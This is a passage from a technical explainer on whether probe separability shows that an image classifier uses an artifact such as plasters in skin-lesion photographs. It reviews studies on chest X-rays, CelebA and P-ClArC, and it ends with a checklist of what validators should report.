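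A probe then predicted past or present tense from each network's activations. For one architecture, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the network trained without variation in tense and 82.9% accurate on the comparison network, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for whether the subject was singular or plural were 78.8% and 79.5% accurate, and those for the object were 75.5% and 76.1% accurate. The restricted networks did the main task at least as well as the comparison networks on the restricted test sentences, which confirms that they didn't need the missing information.

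Much of the encoding came from the pretrained word vectors these networks started with, which already carry grammatical information. When the same architecture started with random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Pretraining on ImageNet can likewise contribute to the encoding of plasters. Pretraining wasn't the whole explanation for tense, though, because even with random word vectors, networks trained with and without variation in tense gave similar probe scores.

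These experiments hold the property constant, whereas a developer's network usually receives photographs both with and without plasters. A further experiment with artificial strings is closer to that case. The task was to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* at a random later position in half the strings, regardless of the answer. A probe still detected the *c* well above chance. Smaller networks did the main task equally well but encoded the *c* less well. Spare capacity may be one reason a network keeps information it doesn't need.

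They conclude that probing accuracy cannot identify the information a network relies on, and add that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. Their networks were small by current standards, but one clear case of a network encoding something useless to its task is enough to support the argument.

### Reading race from chest X-rays

The same question arises in medical imaging with patients' characteristics. An earlier study found that a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays also encoded patients' race, and concluded that such networks might use it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined the test behind that conclusion. The test is a form of re-probing that freezes the backbone, replaces the last layer and trains the new layer to predict race.

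Sorting objects by colour and by shape illustrates three ways in which two tasks can be related. In scenario A, each task needs a different feature, so a shape probe would fail on a network that learned only to recognise colours. In scenario B, both tasks need the same features but weight them differently, so a shape probe succeeds even though shape is irrelevant to the colour decision. In scenario C, the tasks share both the features and the direction, so solving one also solves the other. The probe succeeds in both B and C, but only C implies that the network's decision uses shape.

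To show that this matters in practice, they probed four DenseNet-121 backbones using 127,118 CheXpert X-rays, split by patient into training, validation and test sets. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group from the other two.

| Backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
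| Trained on ImageNet, no X-rays | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, untrained | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet backbone cannot have learned to use race to detect disease, because it was never trained on X-rays, yet it scored as high for race as the disease networks did. Even the untrained backbone scored well above 0.5. For biological sex, all the trained backbones, including the ImageNet one, scored above 0.90.

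Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". The probe will be positive if the network uses race, but it may also be positive if the network doesn't. Its sensitivity is 100% only if it is at least as powerful as the layers that follow and has enough images. A positive result is less informative when the specificity is lower. Suppose a validator thinks there is a 50% chance that a corrected network uses plasters. If the test were positive for 70% of the networks that don't use them, a positive result would raise the probability to 59%. If it were positive for every network, the probability would stay at 50%.

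They then trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as the network trained on disease alone, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.87 for X-rays without findings. Its average AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of a probe on the disease network. If the disease network had encoded race as strongly as one trained to do so, the gap should have been small. In the multitask network, the main directions of variation for sex, disease and race were also largely separate, which resembles scenario B.

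This evidence is weaker than the argument about the test itself. Glocker and colleagues found no strong sign that the disease network used race, but they warn that their plots could miss weak effects. After they resampled the test set to match the groups in age and in how common the disease was, the network detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of cases in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. Race could contribute to this gap, as could errors in the labels or the small number of Black patients in the training data, and the probe score cannot distinguish between these causes.

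### A robust classifier with a separable attribute

The studies so far concern either uncorrected networks or corrections that leave the probed layer unchanged. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) probed networks after several corrections, including GroupDRO, which can change the whole backbone. Their ResNet-18 networks predicted whether people in CelebA were blond, with gender as the artifact. For each network, they froze the backbone and trained a linear probe to tell men from women. With the backbone frozen again, they trained a new head for hair colour on the original data, in which blond men are rare. In a separate test, they continued ordinary training of the whole network for 30 epochs.

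The comparison includes Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that a first network misclassified, and the paper's own method, which penalises the difference between the mean activations of men and women with the same hair colour. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Correction | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy of the gender probe | Worst-group accuracy with a new head fitted to biased data | Worst-group accuracy after 30 more epochs of ordinary training |
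|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 93.2 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1 | 93.4 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 80.6 | 91.9 | 42.2 | 43.7 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 92.5 | 40.7 | 42.6 |
| GroupDRO with the penalty on means | 88.0 | 72.2 | 64.1 | 44.4 |

GroupDRO almost doubled worst-group accuracy, while the gender probe's accuracy fell by less than one point. Just Train Twice also greatly raised worst-group accuracy, and its gender probe was slightly more accurate than the uncorrected network's. A developer who judged these corrections by the probe would have rejected both.

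Deng and colleagues caution that neither the high probe accuracy nor the poor result of the new head shows whether GroupDRO's own head uses gender. High worst-group accuracy shows that any remaining use of gender does limited damage to that group, but the head may still use it. The probe may also have used hair colour, because the study did not compare men and women with the same hair colour.

The last two columns suggest that an unused artifact is not necessarily harmless. With a new head fitted to biased data, the GroupDRO backbone did hardly better than the uncorrected one, at 40.7% against 40.0%. The backbone still contained the artifact information, and using it reduced the new head's training loss, as it had for the original head. The penalty on means made the backbone more resistant, but probe accuracy fell only to 72.2%, so a linear classifier could still recover much of the information.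 After 30 more epochs of ordinary training, even that network fell to 44.4%.

A separable artifact is a risk if somebody will retrain the network on biased data, even if the current classifier doesn't use it. For example, a hospital might keep the backbone and fit a new head to its own photographs. If plasters in those photographs are correlated with a diagnosis, the new head could learn to rely on them. A hospital that only runs the corrected classifier doesn't face this risk.

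The harm a new head does also depends on its task. Deng and colleagues fitted new heads to predict smiling from the backbones trained on hair colour, again with biased data. Worst-group accuracy was 74.2% with the uncorrected backbone and 74.0% with GroupDRO's. Adding the penalty on means raised GroupDRO's accuracy to 79.6% but lowered Just Train Twice's from 71.3% to 68.0%. Deng and colleagues suggest that some features correlated with gender may be useful for recognising a smile, so removing them can hurt. A developer who reduces separability for every possible user may therefore make the backbone worse for some of them.

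### Varying the encoding

A single probe score cannot show that a classifier uses an attribute, but scores from a series of networks can provide evidence. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI Using Shortcut Testing* and applied it to radiology and dermatology. They gave the network a second head that predicts a patient attribute such as age, and multiplied the gradient from that head by a factor before it reached the backbone. A positive factor makes the backbone encode the attribute more strongly, and a negative one less strongly. They trained many networks with different factors, then measured how well a probe could recover the attribute from each network and how unequally each classifier treated different patients.

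If the inequality grows as the attribute becomes easier to recover, the classifier is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. If the inequality stays the same over a wide range of encoding strengths, it probably has another cause. Brown and colleagues found cases where shortcut learning did not explain the inequality.

A developer could test whether networks use what they encode about plasters by training a series of networks, pasting plasters onto the test photographs, and measuring how much accuracy each network loses. If the probe's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 across the series and the loss grew with it from one point to nine, it would be reasonable to conclude that the networks used this information. A loss of about two points throughout would suggest that the probe was detecting information the classifier didn't use, and that the small loss came from the pasted plasters covering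 the lesions.

This answers the objection that probe scores have nothing to do with use, but it requires training many networks, and the second head may change features other than the attribute. For a conspicuous plaster, all the networks might score close to 0.99, which would leave too little variation to learn from. The results also apply to a way of training rather than to the particular network that a developer has corrected. GroupDRO and deep feature reweighting can change how the head uses an artifact without changing how the artifact is encoded, so a relation between probe score and use found in uncorrected networks may not hold after correction.

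### Evidence to collect besides the score

A high probe score alone does not show that the classifier uses plasters. A validator also needs evidence that the layers after the probed one respond to them. The most direct evidence comes from changing the photographs without changing the network. The validator pastes a plaster onto each of a set of clean photographs and records how each class output changes. A second version of each photograph should have a same-sized patch of ordinary skin in the same place, since the plaster may hide part of the lesion. The difference in outputs between the two versions estimates the effect of the plaster itself.

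If pasting plasters onto 100 melanoma photographs changes none of the diagnoses, the true rate of changed diagnoses could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 300 photographs and no changes, this bound falls to about 1%. Both bounds assume that the pasted plasters are as varied as real ones. The validator should also report the changes in the classifier's outputs, because a plaster can push many melanomas towards "mole" without changing any diagnosis in the sample.

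With a linear head, the validator can also calculate each class's response from the weights and the change in activations between the two versions. This shows whether a small effect on the output comes from near-zero weights along the plaster's direction or from large responses that cancel. Cancelling responses are more fragile, because a different kind of plaster might affect the units in different proportions.

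Another option is to change the activations and keep the head fixed. Deng and colleagues removed the direction between the mean activations of men and women, then compared the change in accuracy between two groups of images. For Just Train Twice on CelebA, the changes differed by 55.5 points. This suggests that the head uses gender, but the direction may also contain hair colour, so removing it could damage the intended decision as well. A validator should compute the direction within one diagnosis, as for any plaster CAV, and check how much accuracy on clean photographs falls after removing it. Even then, the edited activations may be unlike any that a real photograph produces, so a change in the output is weaker evidence than a change caused by a pasted plaster.

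If other people will reuse the backbone, the validator should also fit a new head to data in which plasters are correlated with moles, and test it on melanomas with plasters. A second new head, fitted to balanced data, shows how well the features support the diagnosis when plasters don't help predict it. Deng and colleagues' comparison shows why both are needed. With balanced data, new heads on their backbones reached a worst-group accuracy of roughly 79–84%, but with biased data, a new head on the GroupDRO backbone reached only 40.7%. They also fitted the two kinds of head differently, so a validator should use the same procedure for both and change only the photographs.

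## What a fall in separability shows

If the AUC for plasters falls after a correction, a developer may conclude that the network no longer relies on them. P-ClArC is a useful test of this inference because it always lowers the AUC of the developer's CAV to 0.5. Dreyer and colleagues removed pattern CAVs, so a refitted linear probe should also have scored about 0.5 on the fitting images, provided the probe read the activations in the same form as the edit. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the fine-tuned network without P-ClArC, and the number after it is with P-ClArC.

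| Network and artifact | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy on artifact images (%) | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, brightened X-rays | 78.8 → 78.9 | 49.8 → 77.4 | 0.86 → 0.66 |
| VGG-16, timestamps | 68.7 → 68.3 | 43.5 → 62.6 | 0.63 → 0.37 |
| VGG-16, collars | 93.7 → 56.6 | 82.8 → 60.8 | 0.37 → 0.19 |
| ResNet-18, hidden message | 81.8 → 60.8 | 56.8 → 59.9 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightened X-rays | 78.2 → 65.2 | 44.3 → 35.1 | 0.90 → 0.02 |
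| EfficientNet-B0, hidden message | 84.2 → 19.7 | 62.9 → 29.6 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Accuracy on artifact images rose in eight of the twelve combinations of network and artifact and fell in the other four. A validator who knew only that the old CAV's AUC had dropped to 0.5 could not tell the first row from the last.

The TCAV score of 1.00 in the last row is easy to misread as evidence that the hidden message still affects the output. For a CAV of length one, the derivative of the corrected network's output along the CAV, taken through the edit, is

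$$\nabla\tilde f(\mathbf{a}')\cdot\bigl(\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{h}\bigr) = 0.$$

A score that included the edit would be 0, because no image would have a positive derivative. The reported score must therefore measure the head alone, whose weights P-ClArC doesn't change. If someone exported the weights without the edit, the network would regain its old sensitivity.

### Damage to the diagnosis

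P-ClArC assumes that clean images do not vary along the CAV. Bareeva and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC 2019 and found that clean photographs with pale skin or white patches scored high on the CAV for light reflections. Those features may help with the diagnosis, and P-ClArC removes them along with the reflections.

Correcting a network can destroy its ability to classify. Bareeva and colleagues projected out the CAVs for plasters, skin-marker ink and reflections in an EfficientNet-B0. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 85.3% to 51.5%, and the F1 score fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. A network that calls every lesion a mole would get the same scores if 51.5% of the photographs show moles. Its precision for moles would be 51.5% and its recall 100%, giving an F1 score of 68%. The other seven diagnoses would score 0, so the average over all eight would be 8.5%. Plasters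 cannot mislead such a network, because it gives the same answer for every photograph.

This kind of failure can even look like success on artifact images. Bareeva and colleagues trained a bird classifier to associate a green box with class 1. After P-ClArC, its accuracy rose from 12.1% to 100% on birds with the box but fell from 98.8% to 40.1% on clean pictures. The F1 score again matches that of a classifier that always gives the same answer, this time class 0, which was the correct class for all the birds with the box.

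Average accuracy on clean images can also hide damage to particular classes. In the timestamp experiment, P-ClArC lowered VGG-16's accuracy by only 0.4 points over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but Dreyer and colleagues found a significant drop in accuracy on classes that depend on similar features, such as digital clocks.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain when removing a feature should hurt. They use two probabilities. For a feature value $x$ and a label $y$, with the rest of the text held fixed, these are

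$$\text{PN} = P\bigl(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x,\, Y = y\bigr), \qquad \text{PS} = P\bigl(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x,\, Y \neq y\bigr),$$

where $Y(\cdot)$ is the label the example would have after the change in brackets. The probability of necessity, PN, is high if replacing the feature would usually change the label. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is high if adding the feature would usually produce the label. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious if it is not sufficient, but some spurious features are still necessary.

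The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence are neither necessary nor sufficient for any answer. Word overlap between the sentences is necessary, because replacing a shared word usually breaks the inference. It isn't sufficient, because "the nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't follow from "the pilot thanked the nurse".

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on data in which the feature was unrelated to the answer, then applied iterative nullspace projection. Word overlap became hard to detect after about 300 rounds. At the same point, task accuracy dropped sharply on sentence pairs with high overlap in which the first sentence did not imply the second. Removing information about exclamation marks had little effect on the task. Each round also deletes a dimension, which could itself reduce accuracy,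 but the small effect in the exclamation-mark runs suggests this is not the main explanation.

A plaster is like the exclamation marks, because the diagnosis would be the same without it. A CAV for reflections that also responds to pale skin may be closer to word overlap. Separability along such a vector can therefore fall because the network has lost information the diagnosis needs.

Equalising the overall means can force an error even when the artifact is completely irrelevant. Suppose a linear head's mole output is scaled to average 1 for clean photographs of moles and 0 for clean photographs of other lesions. If half the clean photographs show moles, their average output is 0.5. Equalising the mean activations gives every linear output the same average in both groups, so the plaster photographs must also average 0.5. Since they all show moles, the correction has made a plaster count as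 evidence against a mole.

He and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose a share $\pi_1$ of the artifact images and $\pi_0$ of the clean ones have the diagnosis, and the diagnosis raises a linear score by $d$ in both groups. If the two groups have equal mean scores, images with the artifact must be shifted by $-(\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,d$ relative to clean images with the same diagnosis. In their chest X-rays, a collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a chest tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUC for distinguishing X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a tube from X-rays with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614. The version of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis kept the overall AUC at 0.865.

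A plaster AUC of 0.5 over all photographs is therefore the wrong target if plasters accompany a diagnosis, because reaching it means removing information about moles. Comparing only photographs of moles avoids this problem.

### Forms a linear probe cannot find

A correction can also leave the artifact in a form that a linear probe misses. On the face photographs after LEACE, linear probes scored only slightly above chance on new images, but He and colleagues found that small neural networks reached average AUCs between 0.863 and 0.903.

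This can matter even if the layer feeds a linear head. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a linear head with more than two classes can recover what a linear probe cannot. In the earlier example, a plaster moves a unit from 0 to either 1 or −1, which no linear probe can use. Suppose the head gives three diagnoses the outputs $a$, $0.5$ and $-a$, where $a$ is the unit's activation. Clean photographs get the second diagnosis, because 0.5 is larger than 0, and photographs with a plaster get the first or third. Each output on its own still has an AUC of 0.5, as the limit on linear outputs requires, but choosing the largest output is nonlinear.

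Ravfogel and colleagues proved this for any number of regions that linear boundaries can separate, and tested it on short biographies. They removed gender from BERT's activations with a linear method, then trained classifiers to reveal gender through the class they predicted. Four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all of it. They chose these classes to reveal gender, so the result shows that such leakage is possible but gives little evidence about ordinary heads. In their two-class experiments, classifiers trained to predict professions leaked much less than those trained to reveal gender.

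With two classes a guarantee is available. Suppose the head predicts "mole" for a share $p_1$ of plaster photographs and $p_0$ of clean ones, and the two groups are equally large. Anyone could use the head's answer as a plaster detector, and its accuracy would be

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_1 - p_0\rvert.$$

This detector is a linear rule, so if no linear rule is more than 52% accurate, $p_1$ and $p_0$ can differ by at most four percentage points.

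The guarantee holds only if no threshold on any linear score detects plasters, and equal means do not ensure this. For example, on the single unit above, the rule "greater than 0.5" detects plasters with 75% accuracy. The guarantee also limits only how often each diagnosis appears. Plasters could switch as many diagnoses from mole to melanoma as from melanoma to mole without changing either share. A validator would find this by pasting plasters onto photographs and comparing each photograph's diagnosis before and after.

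### Signals that bypass the probed layer

Unlike VGG-16, a ResNet has connections that skip layers. Each block adds its input to the result of its convolutions:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{in}} + g(\mathbf{a}_{\text{in}}).$$

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 is inside $g$, so its activations are only part of what the head receives. Suppose a plaster raises one unit by 3 in both $\mathbf{a}_{\text{in}}$ and $g$, which vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one. A correction that removes the plaster's effect on $g$ lowers the AUC in $g$ from 0.98 to 0.50. In the sum, the AUC falls only from above 0.99 to 0.93, because a plaster still raises the unit by 3 through $\mathbf{a}_{\text{in}}$. The validator should read the activations after the addition.

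The network may also replace one artifact with another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear models that have more features than training examples and use the smallest weights that fit the data. In a version of its example, the lesion's shape, a plaster and skin-marker ink all have the value 1 in the only training photograph, and the model must output 2. The smallest weights are then 2/3 for each feature. Without the plaster, the weights are 1 for shape and 1 for ink, so the model relies 50% more on ink.

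Khani and Liang found the same effect in a network that predicted from celebrity portraits whether a person was wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour made the network less robust to earrings. In ISIC 2019, where ink also appears beside moles, the score for plasters could fall because the correction worked on them, while the network comes to rely more on ink. The validator should therefore test the other known artifacts.

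### Falls within the noise

A small fall may be due to chance, even in a large dataset. Before their main experiment, He and colleagues used shuffled labels to estimate how much an attack could gain by chance. This margin was 0.078 for the chest X-rays and 0.023 for the faces. Each X-ray test fold had only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test images but not for variation from retraining the probes.

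The control is the uncorrected network after the same fine-tuning, and it needs to be probed in the same way. If the AUC falls by 0.06 in the corrected network and 0.04 in the control, and each fall has an independent standard error of 0.02, the estimated contribution of the correction is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.028, so the correction may have contributed nothing.

### When a fall is informative

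A fall in separability is good evidence that the correction changed the encoding if it is larger than the control's fall, appears in the activations the head receives, and remains when the validator compares only photographs with the same diagnosis. Accuracy on clean photographs should not drop for any diagnosis. The best target for the new score is the AUC of the balanced reference network, and a small neural network used as a probe should approach its own reference score.

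Joshi and colleagues provide some evidence that this target is sensible for an irrelevant artifact. They measured compression, the number of bits needed to send the artifact labels without the activations divided by the number needed with them. In the earlier invented example with 400 photographs, compression would fall from 6.1 to 2.4. For exclamation marks that accompanied one answer in the training data, they found a compression of 47.6 after ordinary training and 10.2 after training on a balanced sample. Probe accuracy fell only from 100% to 97.7%, so the target can be well above chance. For word overlap, compression was 3.5 after ordinary training and 3.6 with balanced data, as expected for a feature the task needs.

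Two other methods, which reduce the influence of examples that the artifact makes easy, left compression for the exclamation marks at 42.9 and 48.5. A network can therefore go through a correction without approaching the balanced reference, so when one does approach it, the result is informative about the encoding.

Suppose a linear probe for plasters among moles has an AUC of 0.97 on the original network, 0.96 on the control, 0.81 on the corrected network and 0.80 on the balanced reference. Suppose also that accuracy on clean photographs stays within half a point for every diagnosis. The developer can then say that the corrected network encodes plasters about as weakly as the balanced reference, whose training gave it no incentive to rely on them.

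A fall in separability would not show that the head ignores plasters. If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread, then at an AUC of 0.81 plasters could still shift the difference between two class outputs by up to 1.24 standard deviations on average. At an AUC of 0.55, the limit is 0.18. The average effect on a linear head is tightly limited only when the AUC is close to 0.5, and even then individual photographs can change by more.

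The fall in separability is better evidence about future classifiers, because the penalty that cut the accuracy of Deng and colleagues' gender probe from 92.5% to 72.2% also made a new head more robust when it was fitted to biased data.

### Separability and behaviour together

The table combines the change in separability with the change in accuracy on artifact images. In the two rows where separability fell, it fell along the old CAV, where P-ClArC forces it to fall.

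| Separability | Accuracy on artifact images | Case | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | Improved | P-ClArC in VGG-16, brightened X-rays (Dreyer and colleagues): 49.8% → 77.4%, with clean accuracy unchanged | The correction helped and did no visible harm. A refitted probe would have to show whether less information about brightness remains. |
| Fell | Did not improve | P-ClArC in EfficientNet-B0, hidden message (Dreyer and colleagues): 62.9% → 29.6%, with clean accuracy down to 19.7% | The edit destroyed information the diagnosis needs. The developer should reject it. |
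| Did not fall | Improved | RR-ClArC in ResNet-18, hidden message (Dreyer and colleagues): 56.8% → 71.2%, with the probed layer frozen | The layers after the probed one rely less on the message. A new head fitted to biased data could bring the shortcut back. |
| Did not fall | Did not improve | Invented: AUC 0.99 → 0.98, accuracy with pasted plasters 71% → 72% | Either the correction failed or the network hardly used plasters. Pasting plasters onto photographs for the original network would distinguish the two. |

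Interpreting any row requires the network's accuracy on clean images. Without it, the bird network that assigned every picture to class 0 would belong in the first row.

### What to report

He and colleagues recommend that anyone auditing a network after removing an attribute report results within each diagnosis and include nonlinear probes.

1. The layer, the exact point where the validator read the activations, and whether the correction could change them.
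2. The number of different plasters and clean photographs used for fitting and for testing, with their diagnoses.
3. The kinds of probe, how the validator chose their settings, and the AUC of each refitted probe among photographs with the same diagnosis.
4. The same scores for the original network, the uncorrected network after the same fine-tuning, and a balanced reference network if one exists.
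5. A confidence interval for the fall, and the smallest fall the test could have detected.
6. Accuracy on clean photographs for each diagnosis, and how often the network predicts each one before and after the correction.
7. The change in the network's outputs and diagnoses when the validator pastes plasters onto photographs, and the same test for other known artifacts.
8. Whether the developer claims that the classifier uses plasters less, that its activations encode them less, or both, with the evidence for each claim.
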